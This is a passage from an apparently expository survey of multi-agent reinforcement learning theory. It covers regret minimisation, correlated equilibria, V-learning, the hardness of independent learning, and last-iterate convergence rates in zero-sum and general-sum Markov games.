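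Sayin and colleagues proved two versions of the result. In the first, the temperature stays above a small positive limit, and the value estimates end up within a distance of the equilibrium values proportional to that limit. This version requires that the players can reach every state from every other by some sequence of actions. In the second, the temperature falls to zero slowly enough that the estimates converge exactly, but every state must be reachable whatever actions the players take. In both versions, the guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of the policies played. Unlike minimax-Q, the method also learns an exact or approximate best response if the opponent's policy settles and keeps giving every action positive probability.

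The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the two timescales can separate very slowly. In the simulations, α was 1/c^0.9 and β was 1/c after c visits to a state, so α is only twice as large as β after 1,000 visits and ten times as large after ten billion. The value estimates still approached equilibrium in games with five states and three actions per player.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to team games as well as zero-sum ones. Each agent learns only from its own payoffs, using a fast estimate that tracks recent payoffs and a slow estimate of long-term values.

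For general-sum games, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) showed in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that such independent learners cannot always find a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the required accuracy increases with the size of the game. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD and holds for every fixed discount factor, even with time-dependent policies. They also gave a slower algorithm that does find one. In games with H steps, its error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H + 1)), provided each agent learns the exact values of its own actions after every episode. With ten steps, halving this bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. V-learning, covered in the next section, is much faster, but the agents need shared randomness to play the equilibrium it finds.

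## Learning by low regret and what average play reaches

An agent can also learn without solving stage games or modelling the others, as long as it makes sure that no fixed alternative would have earned it much more over time. If all agents do this in a one-state game, their average play approaches a CCE. In Markov games, agents that act independently cannot in general do this efficiently. The known workarounds use shared random numbers, a very large number of episodes or a weaker notion of equilibrium.

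### Regret in a one-state game

Suppose agents play a one-state game for T rounds, and let xᵢᵗ be agent i's mixed strategy in round t. Agent i's external regret is the most it could have gained by playing one action in every round while the others played as they did:

Regᵢ = maxₐ′ Σₜ [ uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(xᵗ) ].

Average play μ is the distribution over joint actions that results from picking one of the T rounds at random and having every agent use its strategy from that round. Dividing the regret by T gives

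Regᵢ / T = maxₐ′ Σₐ μ(a) [ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ].

The right-hand side is the most agent i can gain by committing to an action before a mediator draws from μ. So μ is an ε-approximate CCE exactly when every agent's average regret is at most ε. If total regret grows more slowly than T, ε shrinks to zero. The agents randomise independently within each round, but μ can be correlated because their strategies change together over time.

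Swap regret compares the agent's play with rules that replace each action by another, such as daring in every round where it stalled. If φ(a) is the replacement for action a, then

SwapRegᵢ = max over φ of Σₜ Σₐ xᵢᵗ(a) [ uᵢ(φ(a), x₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢᵗ) ].

The best replacement for one action doesn't depend on the replacements for the others. Dividing an agent's swap regret by T therefore gives the sum, over all recommended actions, of the most the agent could gain by disobeying. If this sum is at most ε for every agent, μ is an ε-approximate CE.

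The version of Chicken with a stalling action shows the difference between external regret and swap regret. Suppose that in 100 rounds both drivers swerve 30 times, each dares alone 30 times, and both stall 10 times. Each driver earns 460. Always swerving or always daring would have earned 450, so external regret is −10. If a driver had dared in the 10 rounds where it stalled, it would have earned 3 instead of 1 in each, so swap regret is 20.

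In two-player zero-sum games, if both agents have low external regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of this pair of strategies equals the sum of the agents' average regrets. The agents can play these strategies by randomising independently, without a mediator.

### Multiplicative weights

An agent needs to randomise to keep its regret low against opponents that can predict it. Suppose a win in matching pennies gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, and an agent always chooses the action with the better record. An opponent that knows this rule can win every round. Over T rounds, one of the two fixed actions would have won at least half the time, so the agent's regret is at least T/2.

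Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, avoids this by changing the probabilities gradually:

xᵢᵗ⁺¹(a) ∝ xᵢᵗ(a) exp(η uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢᵗ)),

where η is the learning rate. Take a driver in ordinary Chicken who starts with equal probabilities and uses η = 0.1. If the other driver swerves, swerving pays 6 and daring pays 7, so the probability of daring rises to 0.525. If the other driver dares, swerving pays 2 and daring pays 0, so it falls to 0.450.

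The regret bound has a short proof. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and give each of the agent's A actions the weight exp(η × its total payoff so far). The logarithm of the sum of the weights starts at ln A and ends no lower than η times the best action's total payoff. In each round it rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Combining these facts gives

Regᵢ ≤ (ln A)/η + ηT/8,

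which equals √(T ln A / 2) when η = √(8 ln A / T). In Chicken, payoffs range from 0 to 7, so the bound is seven times as large. After 10,000 rounds it is about 412, which makes average play a CCE to within 0.041. The bound holds however the other agents behave, and it doesn't depend on how many there are.

The update above needs the expected payoff of every action. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took is solving a bandit problem. Dividing that payoff by the action's probability gives an estimate that is correct on average. The agent's regret then grows roughly as √(TA) instead of √(T ln A).

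A method that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published in 2007 keeps swap regret low by running one copy of a low-external-regret algorithm for each action. Copy a recommends a distribution qₐ to use in place of action a. The agent plays a strategy x that these replacements leave unchanged, so that x = Σₐ x(a)qₐ, and gives copy a the payoffs multiplied by x(a). The external regret of copy a then limits how much the agent could have gained by replacing action a with another action.

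### Why several states make low regret harder

Suppose now that agents play a Markov game in episodes of H steps. Agent i's regret is the most it could have gained by using one policy in every episode:

Regᵢ = max over π′ of Σₜ [ Uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Uᵢ(πᵗ) ].

The link to CCE still holds, because one can treat each policy as a single action in a very large one-state game. But low regret becomes difficult to achieve. With ten states, ten steps and five actions, an agent has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, deterministic Markov policies. The regret bound for multiplicative weights depends only on the logarithm of this number, about 161, but no computer can store a weight for each policy.

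One alternative is to run a separate low-regret learner at each state. The difficulty is that a deviation at an early step changes how often play reaches later states, and this effect can vary between episodes.

For example, suppose that at some later state action X pays 1 in the first 50 episodes and 0 in the next 50, while action Y does the reverse. An agent that visits the state in every episode and mixes equally earns 50 in total. Always choosing X or always choosing Y would also have earned 50, so the agent has no regret at this state. Suppose also that a different first move would have led to this state only in the first 50 episodes, and afterwards to a state worth 0.5. Making that move and then choosing X would have earned 50 + 25 = 75. The agent's overall regret is therefore at least 25, even though it has no regret at the later state.

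To rule this out, the learner would need low regret under every weighting that a deviation might give the episodes. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that these weights depend on the other agents' changing policies, which the learner cannot see.

A deviating agent can also use what it observes during an episode. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives a two-step example. At step 1, the agent gets 1/2 if its opponent plays action 1, whatever the agent does. At step 2, it gets 1/2 if their actions match. If the opponent plays action 1 throughout half the episodes and action 2 throughout the other half, every Markov policy earns 1/2 on average. An agent that infers the opponent's action from the first reward and matches it at step 2 averages 3/4. Considering all history-dependent policies makes the problem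 much larger. In the game with ten states, ten steps and five actions, even the logarithm of their number exceeds 50⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

If play continues without resets, it is no longer clear how to calculate regret. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a different policy would have led to different states, so all the agents would have learned from different data. The record of play doesn't show what policies the others would then have used. In a repeated one-state game, by contrast, external regret holds the others' recorded play fixed.

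### The hardness of independent no-regret learning

Requiring an algorithm to have low regret against every possible opponent may be too strong. To reach a CCE, the agents need low regret only when they all run the same algorithm, but Foster and colleagues showed that even this is hard to achieve.

Agents that choose their policies independently produce a sequence of T product policies. If every agent has low regret, a uniform mixture of these policies is a CCE. Foster and colleagues proved that a low-regret sequence of product policies is hard to find by any method, including a central program that knows the whole game. In the table, the game's size n is the largest of the number of states, the number of steps, the number of actions per agent and the number of bits in any reward or probability. Returns lie between −1 and 1, and regret is measured against history-dependent deviations.

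| Agents | Policies in the sequence | Assumption | What no algorithm can achieve in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | PPAD ≠ P | Average regret n^(−1/C) with n^C policies in polynomial time, for any constant C > 4 |
| 2 | Markov | ETH for PPAD | Average regret below some fixed constant with n^(o(log n)) policies and as much time |
| 3 | History-dependent, computable by circuits of size n^C | No efficient randomised algorithm for PPAD | The same as in the first row |
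| m + 1, game unknown | Any | None | Average regret below order 1/m with fewer than 2^(Ω(m)) queries, unless the sequence is exponentially long |

In the last row, each query returns the rewards and the next-state distribution for one combination of state, step and joint action. The numbers of states, steps and actions per agent are all only polynomial in m.

The proof for two agents starts from a one-state game whose Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The agents play it repeatedly within an episode, and the state records their last joint action. Suppose an algorithm finds T product policies with low regret, and one agent deviates from their uniform mixture. The deviator doesn't know at first which of the T policies its opponent is using. By watching the opponent's actions, it can learn to predict them almost as well as if it knew, in a number of steps that grows only with log T, and then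 play a best response. If the deviator still gains little, some policy in the sequence must prescribe something close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. One can find it by checking every policy at every state and step, so finding the sequence is at least as hard as finding the equilibrium.

With history-dependent policies, the opponent could notice the deviation and punish it. The proof therefore adds a third player, which advises one of the other two on a better action and earns whatever that advice would gain. This player can get at least zero however the others behave, so punishment doesn't work. Whether the problem is as hard for two agents with history-dependent policies is an open question. The proof does not carry over directly, because Littman and Stone found a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

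Time-dependent CCEs are still easy to compute by backward induction. This is consistent with these results because backward induction draws a new correlated action at every state, and writing the result as a mixture of product policies may take exponentially many of them.

It is also open whether independent learners can efficiently achieve low regret against Markov deviations alone. Foster and colleagues cite a 2022 positive result by Erez and colleagues. According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, the guarantee in the 2025 version of that work covers only games where agents affect one another's losses but not the transitions.

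### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid the problem by separating training from the policy the agents finally use. During training, each agent sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. For every state s and step h, it keeps a value estimate V_h(s), a visit count and a bandit learner. The values start at H + 1 − h, the most an agent can still earn if each reward is at most 1. At each step, the agent:

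1. Draws an action from the bandit learner for the current state and step.
2. Observes its reward r and the next state s′, and raises the visit count t by one.
3. Updates V_h(s) ← (1 − α) V_h(s) + α [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β ], with α = (H + 1)/(H + t), and caps the value used elsewhere at H + 1 − h.
4. Gives the bandit learner a loss of (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H for the action it took.

The bonus β is proportional to √(H³A/t), up to logarithmic factors, where A is the agent's number of actions. It keeps the estimates optimistic, so rarely visited states look valuable and the agents explore them.

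For example, suppose an agent makes its tenth visit to a state at step 9 of 10, so α = 11/20 = 0.55. Its old estimate is 1.8, the reward is 0.4, the next state has value 0.6 and the bonus is 0.2. The new estimate is 0.45 × 1.8 + 0.55 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 1.47, and the bandit learner records a loss of 0.9.

After K episodes of training, the agents play an output policy that reuses their policies from training. They first draw an episode number k at random. At each step, they look up all visits to the current state at that same step before episode k, and draw one with probability equal to its weight in the value estimate. Each agent then uses its bandit learner's policy from the episode of that visit, and that episode's number becomes k for the next step. The agents share a random seed, so they all draw the same episodes.

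The replay solves the weighting problem from the earlier example. A deviation may change which states play reaches, but at each state the shared index still selects past visits with fixed weights. The bandit learners keep regret low for exactly those weights at every visit count. Applying this guarantee backwards from the last step limits how much a deviation can gain over the whole episode.

V-learning finds a CCE with accuracy ε in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is now the largest number of actions any agent has. With bandit learners that control swap regret, it finds a CE in about H⁵SA²/ε² episodes. In two-player zero-sum games, it finds a Nash equilibrium as fast as it finds a CCE, and the agents don't need a shared seed. Any algorithm needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes for each of these tasks.

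None of these counts contains the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and a learner that estimates a value for each must try them all. In V-learning, an agent keeps one value per state and step, and its bandit learners compare only its own five actions. The other agents' choices affect the payoffs of those actions, but a bandit learner's guarantee holds however the payoffs change. The best earlier bound for general-sum games was H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions. In this example, with ten steps and 100 states, that is about 20 million times V-learning's bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

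The policies that agents use during training may not have low regret. They are product Markov policies and V-learning runs in polynomial time, so the hardness result rules out such a guarantee unless PPAD = P. The hardness result does not apply to the output policy because it can mix as many as K^(KHS + 1) product policies. With a shared seed, agents can also keep regret low while they play, at a rate of T^(2/3), by training for the first T^(2/3) episodes and using the output policy for the rest.

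### Getting a Markov policy

V-learning's output policy is not Markov, because the agents' actions in a state depend on the current index k, and so on the earlier part of the episode. SPoCMAR, the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues mentioned earlier, instead outputs a separate distribution over joint actions for each state and time step. It trains bandit learners one step at a time, working backwards from the last step. While the learners train at one step, the agents follow an already fixed joint policy at all later steps, so the learners' average play can serve directly as the policy for the step being trained.

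SPoCMAR also needs a number of samples that doesn't grow with the number of joint actions. But its fixed joint policies are correlated, so the agents need shared randomness during training as well as afterwards. It is also slower, since training first and then playing the result gives regret of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for V-learning. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning to function approximation, which lets agents generalise across states, and its algorithms can output Markov policies too.

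### Faster rates with full information

Average regret of order 1/√T is the best possible against arbitrary opponents. Agents can do better if they all run the same algorithm and know the expected payoff of each of their actions. Optimistic algorithms treat the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. When every agent changes its strategy slowly, these forecasts are accurate and total regret grows much more slowly.

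Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, brought the error for CCE in Markov games down from order (log T)⁵/T to order (log T)/T. Their algorithm runs optimistic multiplicative weights at every state and step, and slows an agent's learning when the agent is already far ahead of every fixed action. They give these rates for Markov games, where A is the largest number of actions per agent:

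| Equilibrium | Error after T rounds |
|---|---|
| Nash, two-player zero-sum | (log A)/T |
| CE, general-sum | A^2.5 (log T)/T |
| CCE, general-sum | (log A)² (log T)/T |

With 100 actions, A^2.5 is 100,000, while (log A)² is about 21. The improved dependence on T also matters, because if all constants were 1, the older CCE rate would fall below 1/√T only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

These rates hold when each agent can query exact expected rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over the others' current policies. As in V-learning, the agents play the resulting CCE by using a shared index to draw from past policies, so the rates don't contradict the hardness of independent learning.

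### Independent learners with slow early steps

The slower algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues, with its error of order T^(−3/(3H + 1)), needs no shared randomness, even at the end. It keeps regret low against all history-dependent deviations by making agents learn more slowly at early steps than at late ones. The learning rate at step h is proportional to T^(−α), where α = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). With three steps, a million episodes and a base rate of 1, the learning rates are about 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25.

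The agents barely change their early behaviour from one episode to the next, so the chance that a given deviation reaches a later state also changes slowly. The learner at that state therefore faces nearly constant weights and has time to adapt when they drift. Each additional step needs another, slower timescale, which is why the error shrinks so slowly in long games.

In a second version, agents see only their own states, actions and costs, so they have to estimate the values of their actions. They keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes while they do this, and they give every action a minimum probability. This version also requires that play reach every state with at least some fixed probability under all such policies.

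In a discounted game, as with backward induction, only the first steps matter, about log(1/ε) of them up to a constant that depends on the discount factor. Substituting this number for H gives a number of episodes of order (1/ε)^(O(log(1/ε))) if the other quantities stay fixed. This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. Given the conditional hardness result for discounted games mentioned earlier, this may be close to the best possible.

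The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. With γ = 0.9, total costs of up to 10, and an accuracy of 0.1, the game has 51 relevant steps, and the bound exceeds 10⁶⁶ episodes even if its constant is 1. Learning can take far fewer episodes than the bound. In four small test games, the largest gain from deviating decreased within 1,000 episodes with exact values and within 500,000 with estimated ones.

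### Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium

D'Andrea and Light instead asked what ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do achieve in general-sum games. Their measure, adaptive Markov coarse regret, considers only one changed action at a time. Let Dᵢ(π; s, b) be agent i's gain from choosing action b once in state s if everyone then follows the current joint policy π. After T steps, the measure is

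(1/T) Σₛ Σᵢ max over b of Σ Dᵢ(πᵗ; s, b), with the inner sum over all visits t to state s,

where negative maxima count as zero. One can calculate this without knowing how the others would have learned after a deviation, because each comparison uses the joint policy in force at that moment.

An agent can keep this regret low by having low external regret at each state, measured with its estimates of the action values, and keeping those estimates accurate for the current joint policy. With N agents, the measure differs from the average statewise regret by at most 2N times the average estimation error.

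When the measure goes to zero, play approaches the set of Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria (MBCCEs). In an MBCCE, a mediator draws a stationary product policy from some distribution, then draws a state according to how often that policy visits it. Each agent sees the state but not the policy, and can either follow the policy at this state or commit to one action. Everyone follows the drawn policy from the next state on. No agent gains on average by committing to an action.

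D'Andrea and Light compare this with stationary CCE in an investment game. Two players move between a bad state, which pays 0, and a good state, which pays each of them 1. Investing costs a player 1/2. In the bad state, the chance of moving to the good state is 0 if neither player invests, 1/3 if one does and 2/3 if both do. In the good state, the chance of staying is 3/4 whatever the players do, so nobody invests there. The discount factor is 4/5.

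In the bad state, a player prefers to invest if and only if the other invests with probability below 1/2. The stationary Nash equilibria therefore have investment probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Stationary CCEs allow no other probabilities, because rewards and transitions depend on each player's investment separately, so correlation has no effect.

MBCCEs allow many more. Suppose the mediator picks policy A or policy B with equal probability. Under policy A, player 1 invests in the bad state with probability 2/3 and player 2 never does. Policy B reverses the roles. If player 1 commits to investing once, it gains 1/26 under A, because player 2 isn't investing, and loses 1/26 under B, because player 2 probably is, so on average it gains nothing. Committing not to invest loses it 1/13 under A and changes nothing under B. The same holds for player 2, so this is an MBCCE in which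 each player invests with probability 1/3 on average. If both players instead used a stationary policy of investing with probability 1/3, each would gain by investing more.

The equilibrium depends on the players not knowing which policy is in use. A player that inferred the policy from the other's recent actions could gain by always investing under A and following its policy under B. An MBCCE also doesn't rule out gains from changing a whole policy, which is why D'Andrea and Light's results don't conflict with the hardness of finding CCEs.

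They proved that two standard methods approach the set of MBCCEs in every finite discounted game that meets mild conditions:

- **Actor-critic.** Each agent learns from one continuing run, using estimated action values (the critic) to adjust its policy (the actor). It sees the joint action and its own reward. The policies have to change more slowly than the value estimates, and uniformly random play must be able to lead from any state to any other.
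- **Policy gradient.** Each agent adjusts its action probabilities after every episode in the direction that its own returns suggest would pay more. It sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. The expected regret measure falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 1,000 times as many episodes.

In some cases play reaches a stronger equilibrium. If the policies converge and play keeps visiting every state often enough, the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium. If the number of agents N is large and each has little influence on the transitions, as in some traffic games, averaging the joint actions at each state gives an approximate stationary CCE, with error roughly proportional to 1/N.

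### Turning an average into a policy

Except in two-player zero-sum games, agents cannot in general deploy average play by each averaging its own policy. Suppose that in a repeated game of Chicken, driver 1 dares and driver 2 swerves in half the rounds, and they do the reverse in the other half. Average play then matches the coin toss described earlier, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5. If each driver instead follows its own average policy, it dares independently with probability 1/2. The drivers then crash a quarter of the time and each expects only 3.75, while either could get 4 by always swerving.

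To reproduce the average, the agents have to store their past policies and make the same random draw among them each time they play. With ten steps, five actions and a million episodes of V-learning, each agent stores up to 50 million probabilities, compared with 5,000 for a single Markov policy with 100 states. The draw may also have to stay hidden, just as each driver in Chicken must not see the mediator's recommendation to the other.

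The agents also cannot rely on their final policies from training. Policies can cycle forever even when average regret is low, so the final ones may be far from any equilibrium.

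## When the policies in use settle and when they cycle

Agents often have to act on their current policies rather than an average of past ones, for example because each policy is a neural network and there is no simple way to average thousands of networks. Whether the current policies settle at an equilibrium depends on the learning rule and the game.

### Three kinds of convergence

Learning produces a sequence of joint policies, called iterates. There are three ways for it to approach equilibrium:

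- In average-iterate convergence, the average of all policies so far approaches an equilibrium.
- In best-iterate convergence, the lowest exploitability reached so far goes to zero.
- In last-iterate convergence, the exploitability of the current policies goes to zero.

Last-iterate convergence implies best-iterate convergence, but the converse is false. Suppose exploitability in round t is 1/t when t is a power of 2 and 1 otherwise. The best iterate keeps improving, but the current policies are usually bad. Agents may be unable to tell which iterate was best, because that requires calculating best responses.

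Average-iterate convergence can occur without either of the others. In matching pennies, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the agents' probabilities of heads. Agent 1's expected payoff is then xy, agent 2's is −xy, and the exploitability is |x| + |y|. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. In gradient play, each agent moves in the direction that raises its own payoff. With a step size of 0.1 and simultaneous updates, this gives

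x ← x + 0.1y, y ← y − 0.1x.

The combined move is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 0.1²) = √1.01. Starting from (0.5, 0), the agents circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. After 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away, at about (−0.70, 0.42), and exploitability has risen from 0.5 to 1.13. The best iterate is still the starting point, but the average of the first 100 points, about (−0.04, −0.12), has an exploitability of only 0.16.

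Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1 and uses the new x, the circling continues, but the distance neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. The outward drift therefore comes from simultaneous updates.

### Turning the spiral inwards

Extragradient methods look one step ahead. Each agent makes a trial update, calculates its gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In matching pennies, the two stages combine to

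x ← 0.99x + 0.1y, y ← 0.99y − 0.1x.

Each step now multiplies the distance by √(0.99² + 0.1²) = √0.9901, so after 100 steps it has shrunk to 0.61 of its original size. At the trial point, the opponent has already begun to respond, so the gradient points slightly inwards.

Extragradient needs two gradients per step. Optimistic methods need only one, because they use the previous gradient to predict the next:

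x ← x + 0.1(2y − y_previous), y ← y − 0.1(2x − x_previous).

The gradient rotates as the agents circle, and extrapolating this rotation has nearly the same effect as looking ahead. The distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 times its original value.

Regularisation penalises extreme policies. If agent 1 subtracts 0.05x² from its payoff and agent 2 subtracts 0.05y² from its own, ordinary gradient play gives exactly the same updates as extragradient. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, has a similar effect.

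Unlike looking ahead, a penalty can shift the point at which the agents settle. Suppose the stakes in matching pennies are 0.6 when agent 1 plays heads and 1.4 when it plays tails. At equilibrium, agent 1 plays heads with probability 0.7 and agent 2 with probability 0.5, so x = 0.4 and y = 0. With the same penalties, the agents settle at about x = 0.396 and y = 0.040. They can remove this error by penalizing distance from a reference policy and periodically resetting the reference to their current policies. In this game, each reset reduces the remaining distance from equilibrium by about 90%.

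Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) applies regularisation to action probabilities. Its updates maximise expected value minus two penalties, one for distance from a reference policy called the magnet and one for distance from the current policy. If the magnet is uniform, the update has the closed form that *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) gives:

π_new(a) ∝ [ π(a) exp(ηq(a)) ]^(1/(1 + αη)),

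where q(a) is the action's value, η the step size and α the strength of regularisation. With α = 0, this is multiplicative weights. A positive α makes the exponent less than 1, which flattens the policy at every update. At a fixed point, π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/α), so the agents play the logit quantal response equilibrium described earlier, with precision 1/α.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that a fixed magnet leaves exploitability above zero. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) instead subtracts a penalty from the rewards and periodically resets the reference policy, and in theory it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

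### How feedback limits the rate

When players in a zero-sum one-state game see the expected payoff of every action, the last iterate of optimistic methods converges geometrically, while the error of the average iterate falls only as 1/T. The geometric rate depends on the game. If all payoffs in matching pennies were ten times smaller, 100 extragradient steps would reduce the distance to equilibrium by only about 0.5 per cent. Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that for some algorithms, including optimistic mirror descent, no last-iterate bound of order 1/T holds uniformly across games.

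Players that see only the reward of the action they took face a harder problem. They can make their average policies converge at a rate of t^(−1/2), but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that their current policies cannot converge that fast. In the games used for the proof, player 1 wants to avoid a loss of 1, which occurs with these probabilities:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
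|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Player 1: down | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, player 2 mixes equally between its actions for any ε, while player 1 plays up with probability 0.67 if ε = 1/12 and 0.40 if ε = −1/12. But once player 2 mixes equally, each of player 1's actions loses half the time, so player 1 cannot learn ε from its losses.

If player 2's probability of choosing left is off by δ, the chance of losing with up differs by 4δε between the games with +ε and −ε. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds. To keep exploitability near f in every round, player 2 must keep δ near f or below, while player 1 must distinguish games with ε near f. The players therefore need about 1/f⁴ rounds, so exploitability falls at a rate of t^(−1/4). If we ignore constants and logarithms, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds, compared with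 10,000 at the rate for averages.

The limit depends on how one measures the error. Fiegel and colleagues' t^(−1/4) bound applies to the root-mean-square exploitability. If only the expected exploitability has to be f, player 2 can play far from equilibrium in a fraction f of the rounds, which gives player 1 more information and changes the limit to t^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues also gave algorithms that achieve both rates up to logarithmic factors. One has the players alternate between exploring and playing their current best estimate, using a shared random number to synchronise the two phases. The other uses strong regularisation and requires the players to know the number of rounds in advance.

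These limits assume that players don't see each other's actions. If they do, they can estimate every entry of the payoff table and play an equilibrium of the estimated game. Fiegel and colleagues note that this restores the t^(−1/2) rate, provided the players try every action often enough. With enough exploration, then, the slower rate is due to hidden actions rather than noise in the rewards.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues proved a high-probability convergence rate of t^(−1/8) for one-state games, then improved it to t^(−1/5) in 2025. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues improved it further to t^(−1/4) in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026). Their regulariser, the log-barrier, is the sum of −log π(a) over all actions. It becomes very steep as an action's probability approaches zero, which helps because the players' value estimates are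 very noisy for rare actions.

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved the same rate for players that choose points from convex sets, as in pricing or routing, in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. These players see the exact payoff of the two chosen points rather than the result of a randomly drawn action, so the two results are not directly comparable.

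### Zero-sum Markov games with drifting stage games

In a Markov game, the players must also learn the values that define each stage game. In the matching game worth about 0.562, a player that estimates the value of playing again as 0 should choose action 1 with probability 0.5. If the estimate rises to 0.5, the right probability falls to 0.444, and at the true value it is 0.438. The equilibrium therefore moves as the estimates change, and the policies have to follow it. The estimates need to change slowly enough to keep the policies stable, but not so slowly that they delay learning.

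Sayin and colleagues handled this with two timescales, but their guarantee for policies applies to an average. Cai and colleagues (2023) gave the first last-iterate rate for the policies in use at every step of a single continuing run, t^(−1/(9 + ν)) for any fixed ν > 0. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) improved the rate to t^(−1/4). Halving the error now takes about 16 times as many steps, down from more than 512 times.

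Zhang's algorithm keeps two value estimates for each state. A fast estimate averages the observed rewards and next-state values, and a slow estimate defines the stage games. The players proceed as follows:

1. Hold the slow estimates and the strength of regularisation fixed until play has visited every state at least once.
2. At each visit, update the policy with a log-barrier and update the fast estimate.
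3. Once all states have had a visit, move each slow estimate towards the fast one, by no more than a set limit.
4. Reduce the regularisation, but do so more slowly if the two estimates are still far apart.
5. Repeat.

So every state gets at least one policy update before its stage game changes. The fast estimate can average out noise without disturbing the policies.

The proof splits the error into two parts. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, let Δ be the largest exploitability in any stage game defined by the slow estimates w, and let B be the largest difference between w and the values of those stage games. Then the exploitability of the current policies, from the worst starting state and in the original units, is at most 2(Δ + B)/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this bound guarantees an exploitability below 1 only if Δ + B is less than 0.005.

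The t^(−1/4) bound holds with high probability at all steps simultaneously. It requires that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some number L. In a game that always alternates between two states, L = 1. The Big Match violates the condition, because play never returns once the row player stops. If A and A′ are the two players' numbers of actions, the bound on exploitability is

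(A + A′)(L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4) ],

up to constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9, two actions per player and L = 1, it falls below 1 only after about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, even if those constants and logarithms equal 1. A one-state game is also a Markov game, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues rules out a better exponent for the root-mean-square error.

Wei and colleagues in 2021 and Chen and colleagues in 2024 had proved t^(−1/8) for the policies at the end of a training procedure, rather than for those in use throughout. All the rates below are for players that see only their own actions and rewards, and the state where there is one:

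| Result | Game | Rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | one state | t^(−1/8) | high probability |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | one state | t^(−1/5) | high probability |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | one state | t^(−1/3) | expectation |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | one state | t^(−1/4) | root mean square |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | one state | t^(−1/4) | high probability |
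| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | Markov | t^(−1/8) | high probability, final policies |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Markov | t^(−1/8) | expectation, final policies |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Markov | t^(−1/(9 + ν)) | high probability, every step |
| Zhang, 2026 | Markov | t^(−1/4) | high probability, every step |

### Impossibility results for general-sum games

No comparable result exists for all general-sum games, and several theorems rule out classes of learning rules. These theorems apply even to one-state games, but each depends on specific assumptions.

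In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied rules by which agents adjust their mixed strategies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness or memory. They proved that no such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies but only on its own payoffs. This is true even among games with only one equilibrium.

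In outline, suppose each agent has two actions and agent i is indifferent between its own two, given the others' strategies. The others' payoffs could make the current strategies the only equilibrium, so agent i must not change its strategy. Its indifference doesn't depend on its own strategy, so this holds whatever that strategy is. Close to an equilibrium, an agent's deviation therefore cannot by itself bring its strategy back, and the overall motion doesn't contract volumes. This means the motion cannot bring all nearby starting points to the equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, agents using gradient play with infinitely small steps circle the equilibrium forever. Optimistic methods fall outside the theorem because they also use the previous gradient.

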